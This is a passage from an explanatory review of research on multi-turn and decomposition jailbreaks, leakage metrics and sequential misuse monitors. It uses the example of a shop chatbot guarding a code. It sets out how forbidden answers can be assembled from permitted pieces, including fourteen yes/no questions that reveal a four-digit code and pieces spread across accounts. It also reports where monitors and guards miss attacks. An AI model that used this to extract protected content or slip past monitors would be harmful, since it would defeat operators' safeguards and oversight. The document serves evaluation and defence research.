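Single-turn and multi-turn attacks have sometimes had similar success rates when researchers gave the single-turn attacker extra resources to make up for the missing turns. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports a peak success rate of 73.1% for a single-turn attacker with a larger text budget, against 77.4% for one with up to three turns.

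### The same content in one message or several

A more direct test keeps the words the same and changes only the number of messages. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) did this with disguised requests in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They sent each request whole or in a fixed series of pieces, and labelled the outcome by hand. The attacker couldn't use the model's replies to adapt later pieces, and the request was complete only with the last piece.

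Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the single-message version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split version 24.1%. With 382 requests, a three-point difference could be chance. The gap was wider when the models understood the request, with success rates of 28.7% for the single-message version and 36.1% for the split version. Splitting made the request harder for most models to follow, which may have hidden part of its effect.

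Gibbs and colleagues put more weight on a different result, that many attacks worked in one format and failed in the other. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split across messages and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, none worked only when split, and 33.3% worked only as a single message.

However, Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once per format, and a model that answers at random will produce disagreements like these even if the format makes no difference. A request that succeeds half the time, sent twice in the same format, will work at least once in three cases out of four, and in two thirds of those cases it will work only once. The lopsided direction for Claude 3 Opus is better evidence than the total, but those percentages would fit as few as 12 successful attacks, split five to one. They acknowledge that random variation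 could have affected the size of the effect, but doubt that it explains all of it.

Later comparisons give mixed results on whether longer interactions weaken safety checks. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt per attack on the same set of goals and reports that conversations succeeded more often than single messages, and that success rose with the number of turns. The single messages came from a different attack program, so the wording changed along with the number of turns. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals after a single exchange with refusals when a model carried out a task over many steps. The average difference across eight models was 6.3 percentage points, with four models refusing more often in the longer setting and four less often. The two settings also used different prompts and tools, and no user was trying to wear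 the model down, so the result bears more on length than on persuasion.

### Context can also help the model refuse

A refusal stays in the conversation and can influence every later reply. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 54.7% after five turns. The rate was only 6.64% in the 29% of conversations where the model's first reply was a refusal, which implies a rate of about 74% in the rest.

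Independent chances would give a very different pattern. If each turn had the same independent chance of success and 54.7% of conversations succeeded within five turns, about 47% of those that failed on the first turn would still succeed later. The authors conclude that an early refusal makes the rest of the attack harder. Another possibility is that the model refused the most clearly harmful requests first, and that those would have been difficult in any format. A tester could distinguish these explanations by continuing half of the refused conversations and restarting the other half from scratch.

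Some of Li and colleagues' testers had the same experience. They found it very hard to recover a conversation once RR or LAT had reacted, but against DERTA and CYGNET they could sometimes still get the model to comply. So the turns in a long conversation can help an attacker less than the same number of fresh attempts, at least after a bad start. An average over all conversations can hide this, because it mixes conversations where context helped the attacker with ones where it helped the model.

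On current evidence, extra attempts could explain much of the reported advantage of multi-turn attacks. Context probably has its own effect, but the size of that effect is unsettled, and whether it helps or hinders an attack seems to depend on the model and on what came earlier in the conversation.

### How budgets and judges change the ranking

Unequal budgets also distort comparisons among multi-turn attacks. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five published methods on 159 HarmBench requests and four models. They first ran each method as its inventors intended, with up to 50 messages to the target model. Then they limited every method to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three judges agreed, instead of relying on each method's own judge.

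These are the results for GPT-5, with letters in place of the methods' names:

| Method | Up to 50 messages, own judge | Up to 10 messages, own judge | Up to 10 messages, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| B | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| C | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| D | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| E | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Method E rose from last to second, while Method B fell from second to last. The order also changed on the other three models. Method A lost 35 points when it had fewer messages. Method B lost little from the smaller message budget, but most of its successes disappeared when the other judges had to agree. Even with 50 messages, that requirement cut its success rate from 71.1% to 12.0%.

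Requiring all three judges to agree may be too strict, since any one of them can reject a real success. The last column is therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how often GPT-5 fails. Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn methods only with one another, so their results don't show how well single-turn retries would have done. But changing the budget and the judge moved one method's score by 70 points, more than the gap between one turn and five in *AutoAdv*.

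### Why most published scores cover only one turn

Many people who build red-teaming datasets don't test conversations. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets, and 19 of them worked on single turns. Of the other three, one looked for self-contradictions in dialogue, one looked for hate speech, and only the third explicitly studied attacks spread over several turns.

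Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study offers little evidence about companies' private testing. The researchers found candidates through public datasets and papers, and invited people whose work had the most downloads and citations. One interviewee described the field as about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so at least some of the interviews probably date from around 2024, and habits may have changed since.

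Single-turn testing may persist because researchers reuse one another's data. Ten of the 22 papers used existing datasets, in at least one case to make the results comparable with those of earlier papers. A researcher who reuses a list of single requests will usually keep the single-turn format too.

A published score from such a test measures how often a model fails when someone asks only once. Whichever explanation is right, the score understates the risk from someone who keeps trying, as Nguyen and colleagues found with plain repetition.

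Single-turn scores can also rank defences in the wrong order. In Li and colleagues' study, automated attacks succeeded less often against CYGNET than against RR (0% against 8.3%), but human testers succeeded more often against CYGNET (70.4% against 51.7%). This is only suggestive, because CYGNET's automated score came from a different set-up. The three defences that Li and colleagues tested both ways ranked the same under both.

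A firm first refusal doesn't reliably predict a safe conversation either. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that when users clarified what they wanted after the model's first reply, conversations that opened with a flat refusal were no safer than those in which the model had complied at least partly. The safety of the first reply still predicted the safety of the whole conversation, so a single-turn score is somewhat informative. For the shop, that means checking whether the assistant's first reply gives anything away, rather than relying on how firmly it refuses.

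### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that aren't meaningfully comparable. To measure what a conversation adds, a tester should compare it with repeated separate attempts, using the same goals, model, safeguards, settings and judge for both. Both should also have the same budget, counting every message sent to the model, so an attack that tries 50 messages and presents the best five as a conversation has used 50.

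A long conversation also gives the attacker feedback, which is easy to overlook. A multi-turn attacker sees each refusal before writing the next message, while a single-turn attacker in many tests gets no feedback. Suppose a tester allows 100 messages to each of 50 shop chatbots. In the first group, the tester sends the same request 100 times, always in a new chat. In the second, the tester also starts a new chat each time but rewrites the request after reading the last refusal. In the third, the tester rewrites the request within continuing conversations. The difference between the first two groups measures the value of feedback and rewording, and the difference between the last two measures the value of context.

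*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the budgets before the test and reporting the results for all of them, because a tester who chooses one afterwards can pick the most flattering. In the shop test, that would mean giving every group's success rate after 1, 10 and 100 messages. The budget's unit also matters. A shop that limits messages per customer should compare groups at the same number of messages, but someone worried about a well-funded attacker might match them on money or computing time. Li and colleagues note that limits on cost could have changed their results, since human testing is far more expensive than automated attacks.

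The judge also has to see enough of the conversation. If a customer works out the code from yes-or-no answers, a judge that reads one reply at a time will record the attack as a failure, whether the tester counts every turn or only the last. Zhang and colleagues' framework allows a judge to read either one reply or the whole conversation, but only a judge that reads the whole conversation could detect that the assistant has revealed the code.

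## The argument that checking single messages can never be complete

A more accurate judge would still miss a code that leaks through yes-or-no answers if it read one reply at a time, because each reply is harmless on its own. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) generalized this argument in *LLM Censorship*, where "censorship" means any method a provider uses to restrict what goes into or comes out of a model. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, using tools such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect better classifiers to solve it.

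Glukhov and colleagues base part of their argument on Rice's theorem, a mathematical result that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether the program will behave in a given way. So no filter can correctly judge every program a model might write. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but checking what a program does is also hard in practice.

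Another part of the argument concerns disguised replies. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to add a number of the customer's choosing to the code and report only the total. An output filter that doesn't have the customer's number can't distinguish that total from, say, the price of an order. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a model can apply any reversible disguise, a filter that checks only replies and has to catch every disguised one must either permit everything or permit nothing. The proof doesn't cover a check that also reads the request, which contains the instruction to add a number.

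### How permitted pieces make a forbidden whole

The argument about composition needs neither programs nor disguises. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e_1, e_2, …, e_n)

where each e is a piece that the model may produce and S is the structure that joins the pieces. The asker requests each piece in a separate conversation and joins them somewhere else. Glukhov and colleagues call this mosaic prompting. They note that Isaac Asimov had described the same loophole in his fiction about robots that may not harm people, in which several robots each do something that seems innocent and together they injure someone.

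The argument assumes that a forbidden text can be divided into permitted pieces, that the check judges each piece without seeing the others, and that the asker knows which pieces to request and how to join them. The first assumption is hard to deny, since every text can be divided into letters and a provider can't ban letters. How often the method works in practice depends on what the asker knows.

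The claim that better classifiers won't help depends on the classifier checking each message separately. Even a perfect classifier would have to give the same verdict to an employee and an attacker who both ask whether the code is even, because their messages are identical. If the classifier could also read the attacker's other thirteen questions, it would have some evidence for distinguishing the two, and the argument would no longer show that it must fail.

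A provider could also refuse every piece that might belong to a forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this can work, but only by severely limiting what the model is useful for. They describe a system that picks its replies from a short list of approved templates. In principle, the provider could check every combination of replies in advance, although the number of combinations grows very quickly. A shop assistant that could only give opening hours and delivery times would never leak the code, but it couldn't help customers with anything else.

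### Fourteen answers to a four-digit code

The most extreme case that Glukhov and colleagues consider is an output filter that permits only two different replies. An asker can still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time if the model can follow instructions for encoding it. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 10,000 codes are equally likely, the shop's code contains log2(10,000) bits, or about 13.3. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so the customer needs fourteen answers.

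The customer can choose all the questions in advance. Any number from 0 to 9,999 can be written with fourteen binary digits, and the customer can ask about those digits in any order. Fourteen people could each ask about one digit in a separate chat and work out the code together afterwards. A filter that blocked either "yes" or "no" would stop them, but would also stop the assistant from answering ordinary questions.

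*Bits Leaked per Query* extends this arithmetic to replies that reveal less than a full bit. If each query reveals I bits about the target on average, an attacker who wants an error rate of ε needs at least log(1/ε) / I queries. If the assistant gave vaguer answers that each revealed a tenth of a bit, the customer would need at least 133 questions instead of fourteen. In experiments on seven models, attacks that used only the text of the answers took about a thousand queries. An operator who knows roughly how much each reply reveals could use this formula to decide how many questions to allow.

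The example is harder for output filters to catch than for input filters. All fourteen questions are openly about the code, so an input filter could block them all, though it would also block some employees' questions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their two-reply case also depends on a fairly permissive input filter. Their argument is stronger when the pieces don't mention the goal.

### Measuring what an asker learns

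An attack success rate records whether a forbidden reply appeared, so it would be zero for a customer who worked out the code from fourteen permitted ones. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the asker learned instead. They compare the probability that the asker gives to the correct forbidden answer before the conversation (p_before) and after it (p_after):

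Leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by p_after makes the second rise count a hundred times as much. Here is the measure for the shop's code, with logarithms to base 2 and a customer who halves the possibilities with each question:

| Truthful answers | Codes still possible (at most) | Chance of guessing the code | Leakage in bits |
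|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 7 | 79 | 1.3% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 13 | 2 | 50% | 6.1 |
| 14 | 1 | 100% | 13.3 |

After seven answers the customer has done half the work, but the measure has barely changed. It is therefore better for assessing the damage after an attack than for detecting an attack in progress. It also ignores how many guesses the customer gets. If the shop's till allows a hundred wrong codes before it locks, a customer with 79 possibilities left can already open it.

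To apply the measure to language models, Glukhov and colleagues used a multiple-choice test that stands in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They selected 744 questions that guard models flagged as unsafe. A small model then tried to answer each one by sending up to six messages to a larger model behind several filters. In one condition, the small model split the question into harmless-looking parts and combined the answers. In the other, it used PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a request until it gets through.

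Splitting the question leaked more information on average and triggered the filters less often. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives figures for a smaller set of 99 questions. Splitting leaked about twice as much information as the jailbreak in three of four comparisons. In the fourth it leaked one and a half times as much, a difference that could be due to chance. When one of the small models split the biology questions, the filters raised an average of 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15 when it used the jailbreak.

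The comparison somewhat favours splitting. The jailbreak had to get a clear answer to a question that the filters were chosen to block, and Glukhov and colleagues suggest this is one reason it did worse. The subject experts behind the test didn't consider its questions explicitly dangerous, so a better score is weak evidence that someone could do harm. The results do show that a model can learn a flagged answer from replies that pass the filters, which an ordinary attack success rate would not measure.

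Removing knowledge from the larger model did not stop the attack. An "unlearning" method cut the model's score on the whole test from 66% to 37.5%, but splitting up requests still extracted about as much information as before. The remaining facts may have been enough for the model to reason from. However, the unlearning was incomplete because the researchers lacked the resources to tune it, and it removed little of the chemistry knowledge.

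### What it costs to limit the leak

A provider could try to limit how much each reply reveals. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if no single reply leaks more than ε on average, k replies to questions chosen in advance leak at most k × ε, plus a term for any dependence between the replies. That term is zero for the shop because the code fully determines every truthful answer, so the limit on average leakage, which counts every possible code as forbidden, is k × ε. If the shop wants a customer to learn no more than one bit from a hundred questions, each reply can leak only a hundredth of a bit.

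The 2024 version includes a defence that would achieve this. The system gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank, where

t = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak)

or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. A yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit, so the shop would have to set t at 1% and leave 99 of every 100 questions about the code unanswered. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's usefulness on those questions falls by the same proportion. The employee who wants to know whether the code has expired gets a reply one time in a hundred, just like the attacker.

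Even then, the guarantee covers only a fixed number of questions. A customer who keeps asking will get one real answer per hundred attempts on average, and all fourteen after about 1,400. So a defence against Socratic questioning can fail to stop scattershot prompting unless the operator also limits the number of attempts.

Both versions of the paper extend the trade-off to every defence that limits leakage in this way, whether or not it uses random blanks. They measure usefulness by how much an honest user learns, and prove that this can't exceed

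ε + (what the user would still not know if told the forbidden answer) + (what the reply teaches an attacker about permitted answers)

If an employee asks whether the code is even, the code alone determines the answer. The middle term is therefore zero, and the last term is also zero if every possible code counts as forbidden. The employee can then learn no more than ε, the same limit that applies to an attacker. If a customer asks about Sunday opening hours, the limit does not restrict the answer, because the hours are unrelated to the code.

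The shop has an easy case because it can tell which questions are about the code. A provider worried about dangerous chemistry would have to work out which facts bear on it, and many of those facts are in school textbooks. It would also need to know the most an attacker could learn from any reply, whatever they already knew. Glukhov and colleagues offer the random blanks as an illustration and did not test them on a model. The limit on usefulness is the stronger result, because it doesn't depend on how the defence works.

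They compare the problem to the history of data privacy. Organisations once tried to protect people by deleting names from datasets, but others could still identify individuals from unusual combinations of the remaining details. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to published figures to limit what anyone can learn about one person. The noise also makes the figures less accurate for honest users.

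### Does the argument matter in practice?

Many harmless facts are available elsewhere, so a model that supplies them may add little to what an attacker could already do. The leakage measure partly allows for this, because it counts only what the asker didn't know before. But the small model in the experiments had no search engine or library. If it could have found the same facts with six web searches, the larger model added only convenience. This objection doesn't apply to the shop, because nobody can look up the code. Convenience can also matter. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the 2023 argument, cites studies in which people used split requests to produce phishing material cheaply and quickly.

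Joining the pieces also takes skill, as the original paper concedes. A model may freely output every letter of the alphabet, but someone who knows how to arrange the letters into a forbidden text already has the text. The composition argument is therefore worrying only when the asker knows enough to plan the questions but not enough to answer them. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the model might also explain how the pieces fit together. Their later experiments support the argument better, because a small model both split the question and joined the answers without a human expert.

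The smaller model often split up the forbidden question badly. Some of its questions left out information the larger model needed to answer, and others just repeated the forbidden question. These were small models from 2024, and Glukhov and colleagues expected later open models to be better at splitting up problems. So the skill needed to split up a question offers some protection, but a provider can't count on that lasting.

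A harder objection to answer is that some goals require a recognisable piece. Glukhov and colleagues found that some of the test questions probably had no good decomposition, because they asked for a single fact that couldn't be deduced from other facts. Such questions were more common in chemistry, which may be why splitting worked less well there than in biology. If a goal can't be reached without one recognisable request, checking each message for that request may be enough. The argument shows that single-message checks miss some forbidden goals, but not how many of the goals that worry providers are among them.

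In *Position*, Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied worst cases and that the people responsible for AI safety may not be looking for guarantees. A check that stops most attackers is worth having even if a proof shows that some will get past it. But Glukhov and colleagues think attackers could exploit composition reliably, whereas an attacker might never find the rare undecidable programs. They also point out that an asker can divide the pieces among several accounts or several companies' models, which they say makes the whole impossible to track. That seems right for rival companies that don't share records, but too strong for accounts at a single company, because the company may be able to link them.

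*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about filters without relying on composition. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it finds that filtering harmful prompts and harmful replies can be computationally intractable for a filter that has no access to the model's internals. It concludes that developers can't leave judgement to a separate filter and need to build it into the model. But building it in would not answer the composition argument. A model with excellent judgement, asked in a fresh chat whether the code is even, has no more information than a filter does, because it doesn't know what else the same person has asked.

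## Monitors that read the conversation so far

A monitor that reads the whole conversation has more evidence than a model in a fresh chat, because few employees would ask a dozen questions in a row about the same four digits. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor and a dataset for testing it, DecomposedHarm, in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) rebuilt the monitor and tested it on the same requests with newer models.

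### The sequential monitor and its test data

According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen and colleagues adapted harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a test set for agents (language models that act through tools such as email and web search). They turned each task into an ordered list of requests that look harmless one by one, and people checked the lists. The agent part of the dataset has 582 harmful lists and 583 harmless ones with the same structure. Without the harmless lists, a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every long series of requests.

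The harmful lists have three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. In each list, a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. That is the last request in 479 lists, and in the other 103, one to six more requests follow it.

The monitor is an ordinary language model with instructions. Each time the user sends a message, the monitor reads all of the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that together they serve a harmful purpose. If the estimate passes a threshold, it halts the conversation. In the shop example, the monitor might give a low probability after "is the code even?" and a much higher one after the fifth question about the digits.

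This differs from scoring each message alone and adding up the scores. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested an adaptation that used addition. It flagged only about 12% of successful jailbreaks, because the scores for single messages rarely rose enough. If each of the shop's fourteen questions scores close to zero, the total is also close to zero.

Chen and colleagues count an attack as caught if the first flag comes at or before the labelled request, and as missed otherwise. A flag on the first request gets full credit, even though the monitor may have had little evidence by then. Later researchers have treated the timing of a flag as a separate problem.

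Chen and colleagues tested their own monitor design with ten models. A small model given worked examples, or told to reason step by step, did better than large reasoning models and cost a fraction as much. Attacks were harder to recognise when the user mixed in random harmless requests.

### What another group found

DecomposedHarm contains only the users' side of each conversation, so Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, write the agent's replies and simulate the results of its tool use. They compared monitors that read only the agent's current message with monitors that read everything up to that point. Each monitor gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. The table shows, for six of the monitor models, the share of harmful conversations each caught under that limit.

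| Model used as monitor | Current message only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 35.0% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 80.7% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82.8% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 96.7% |

As a monitor, Gemma 4 missed 2.5% of attacks when it read the whole conversation, compared with about 19% when it did not. All nine models tested both ways caught more attacks when they read the whole conversation. Llama Guard 4, a guard model that also read the whole conversation, caught 83% of attacks with its standard policy and 89% with a policy written for this test.

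The two columns differ both in how much context the monitor had and in what it rated. The single-message version rated the agent's latest action, while the other also read the user's messages and rated the purpose of the whole series. A third version is a fairer comparison because it rated only the agent's latest action but could also read the earlier conversation. With Gemma 4 it caught 95.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from context.

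Pramod and colleagues say they reproduced only the direction of the original result, because they used the same requests. Their conversations are also artificial. Gemma 4 had access to the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's replies, and it sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked, which could have made the attacks easier to spot. To check, they regenerated 50 harmful conversations without giving Gemma 4 the goal. The whole-conversation monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, so access to the goal probably didn't matter much for that monitor. They didn't report the same check for the single-message monitor.

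The retest supports the designers' claim that a small model is enough. Qwen3.5 4B caught 94.3% of the attacks, slightly more than Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than 17 times as many parameters. The retest gives less support to the designers' advice on prompting. When Gemma 4 used their prompts with worked examples, it gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could meet the 10% limit on false alarms. One of the two sets of examples worked with Qwen3.6. Pramod and colleagues changed some settings, such as averaging five answers instead of taking one, so the retest isn't an exact repeat of the original test.

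The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues reported F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 31% of harmless conversations. Its F1 is 84% in a test with equal numbers of each, but only about 1% in the shop's week of 20 attacks and 10,000 ordinary conversations, where it would raise 19 correct alarms and 3,100 false ones. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason.

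#### Mixing in harmless requests

Pramod and colleagues repeated the designers' test of mixed-in requests, giving each gap between two harmful requests a 50% chance of receiving an unrelated harmless one. This lengthened the average harmful conversation from about 30 messages to 42, counting the agent's messages and tool results. With Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, recall fell for every monitor that could meet the false-alarm limit, but only by one to five percentage points. For Gemma 4 reading the whole conversation, it fell from 97.5% to about 94%.

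The drop is small, probably because the monitor could still read all the harmful requests. But the test added at most one harmless request between consecutive harmful ones. A customer who chatted about delivery times for an hour between questions about the code would separate them with much more harmless text, and a monitor that kept only the last few messages might never read two of those questions together.

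The test also didn't include anyone trying to defeat the monitor. In a small experiment, the researchers had a model reword the agent's messages in 40 conversations that the monitor had caught, telling it each time why the last version had failed. Only two conversations escaped detection within five attempts, but the model couldn't change the user's requests or the agent's actions, which a real attacker would change.

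#### What the monitor is asked

A monitor that looks for malicious purpose anywhere in a conversation can raise false alarms over text that nobody acted on. Pramod and colleagues also tested prompt injection, and their harmless examples were conversations in which the agent received a hostile instruction through a tool and ignored it. When asked about the purpose of the whole conversation, Gemma 4 gave 63% of these the top score and was barely better than chance at telling them from real failures. When asked instead about the agent's latest action, it caught 99.7% of the failures within the 10% limit, and its recall on split-up requests was only about two points lower than with the whole-conversation question.

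#### Cost and delay

A sequential monitor re-reads the earlier requests each time a new one arrives. If a user sends seven requests of equal length, a per-message check reads seven requests in total and a sequential monitor reads 28 (1 + 2 + … + 7). For 50 requests, the totals are 50 and 1,275. In practice, the computation grows more slowly because the software can store its work on text it has already processed.

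In the retest, having the monitor reason step by step instead of giving only a score made its output 38 to 113 times as long, in one case raising it from 235 tokens per conversation to 23,573. Pramod and colleagues measured the benefit as the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. Reasoning raised that chance by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points with Gemma 4 and lowered it by 0.4 to 2.4 points with Qwen3.6. If the monitor has to finish before the user sees a reply, reasoning also delays every reply. For these models, giving only a score seems the better choice.

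### DecompBench: when the parts look harmless

In several of these tests, a monitor that read one message at a time still caught about 80% of the attacks, which is surprising because each part of an attack is supposed to look harmless. One reason is that the monitor read the agent's messages, in which the agent often said what it was about to do. Another is that many of the conversations contain a step that is harmful by itself, such as entering an account without permission. Reading the earlier messages should help more when the parts are better disguised.

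In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) introduced DecompBench, a benchmark designed for that case. It has 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. The tasks are based on 101 outlines that the researchers wrote by hand. Each outline is a set of dependent steps that causes harm only when the whole set is complete. A language model then split each task into three to nine requests, with a mean of six, so that no single request contains all of the harm.

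To check that the parts looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues showed all 1,522 to three guard models, one at a time and without the rest of the task. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% harmless, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%, so each guard flagged between about 40 and 53 parts on average. Even if every flag fell in a different task, that would interrupt only 16% to 21% of the tasks. Some flags may be false alarms, but the benchmark can't show how many because it contains no harmless tasks for comparison.

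One human annotator labelled a random sample of 150 requests and disagreed with the three guards on eight, two and four requests respectively. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because if a guard calls 97% of requests harmless, a person who called every request harmless without reading it would agree with the guard about 97% of the time. A second annotator, or a sample that included some clearly harmful requests, would have made the check more informative.

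The researchers then gave the tasks to seven agents, first whole and then in parts. They cleared the conversation history between parts to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. The agents could still find files and database changes from earlier parts. A task counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it, and as completed only if the agent met all of its checkpoints.

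| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, in parts | Completed, whole task | Completed, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

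The strongest agents completed fewer of the divided tasks than some weaker ones, but refusals explain only part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to complete about half of the tasks, and two thirds of those failures were mistakes in which it refused nothing. Kothamasu and colleagues read some of the transcripts and blame overthinking. If they are right, developers could unintentionally remove this obstacle just by making the agents more capable.

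The scoring looks fairly reliable. About three quarters of the checkpoints use fixed rules to check the result, such as whether a particular row is in a database. A model judged the rest, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample of 150. But GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 each ran only once, so small differences between them may be noise.

DecompBench's designers also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks from another group. Splitting had a smaller effect there, raising the completion rate from 30–33% to 45–51%. This shows that the effect isn't limited to DecompBench's tasks, but the same team ran both sets of tests.

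Kothamasu and colleagues didn't test a monitor that reads all the parts together. Their results show how little the agents' own refusals and the single-message guards caught, but not how much more such a monitor would have caught. The 97% recall on DecomposedHarm is probably an optimistic estimate of that, since its harmful steps are easier to see.

### How false alarms build up over a conversation

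When a monitor checks a conversation after every message, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 4.9% of harmless 50-message conversations (1 − 0.999^50). To keep that share below 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one in 5,000 harmless messages.

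A monitor that re-reads the same text at each check is unlikely to make independent errors. If it passes an ambiguous sentence once, it will probably pass it again. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, 50 checks would interrupt 0.1% of harmless conversations if every verdict within a conversation were the same, and about 4.9% if the errors were independent. The share can't exceed 50 × 0.1%, or 5%, so independent errors are close to the worst case. The per-message rate doesn't show where in this range the real figure lies, so an operator has to measure it on whole conversations.

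Pramod and colleagues took the highest score that each harmless conversation reached at any point, and chose thresholds that no more than 10% of those maximum scores met or exceeded. This accounts for the growing risk of a false alarm as a conversation continues. But the harmless conversations averaged about 28 messages, and much longer ones would give the score more chances to reach the threshold.

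A 10% false-alarm limit is generous for a research test and very high for a shop. In the shop's example week, a monitor with a recall of 97.5% could flag 1,000 ordinary customers while catching 19 or 20 attackers. Monitors can't always meet a lower limit. At 2%, Gemma 4's three main monitors had almost no usable thresholds for either split-up requests or prompt injection, because too many harmless conversations scored as high as the harmful ones.

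Coarse scores make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one whole-number score per message instead of an average of several. At a threshold of 9, it flagged 13.7% of harmless conversations, which was over the limit. At 10, it flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the attacks, and whole-number scores allowed no threshold in between.

A threshold that works on one kind of conversation can fail completely on another. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a detector whose threshold had been set on a different dataset flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample. With new thresholds and about 1,000 chats, one version of the detector had a false-positive rate of 0%, while another had a rate of 11.6% or 20%, depending on which data the researchers used to set the threshold. They had already removed chats containing certain unsafe keywords, so the rates may be higher in real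 traffic.

False alarms can also outweigh a monitor's benefit. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested classifiers for medical chatbots and reports that a weak one halved the rate of harmful answers but flagged 45% of harmless questions, which the paper calls unacceptable in a clinic. A better classifier flagged 16%. At that rate, about half of patients who asked four harmless questions would trigger at least one alarm, if the errors were independent.

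#### When the model has already refused

Whether a flag is a false alarm can depend on what the monitor is for. Pramod and colleagues took harmful conversations and replaced the agent's first harmful action with a refusal, so that no harm followed. With nine of the ten models, monitors that judged the purpose of the whole conversation still flagged 82% to 99% of these conversations. They often treated the refusal as evidence, since a message declining to help with fraud indicates that someone may be attempting it. Monitors that judged only the agent's latest action flagged fewer, 28% to 48% with most models.

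The researchers count all of these as false positives, because the agent was about to stop anyway and each flag takes up reviewers' time. But a shop that wants to know which customers are after its code might want reviewers to see a customer who asked ten questions about the digits before the assistant refused. The shop should decide how to count refused attempts before it sets a threshold, because that choice can make the same monitor look excellent or unusable.

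#### Limiting false alarms over the whole conversation

A statistical method lets a monitor check after every message without letting false alarms accumulate. The monitor keeps a running number M, which starts at 1. After each message, it multiplies M by the probability of that message in an attack divided by its probability in an ordinary conversation.

Suppose that suspicious-looking messages make up 30% of the messages in attacks on the shop and 10% of those in ordinary conversations, and that each message is independent of the others. A suspicious message then multiplies M by 3, and any other message multiplies it by 7/9. In an ordinary conversation these changes balance out, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so M has no tendency to grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then gives

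Probability that M ever reaches 1/α in an ordinary conversation ≤ α

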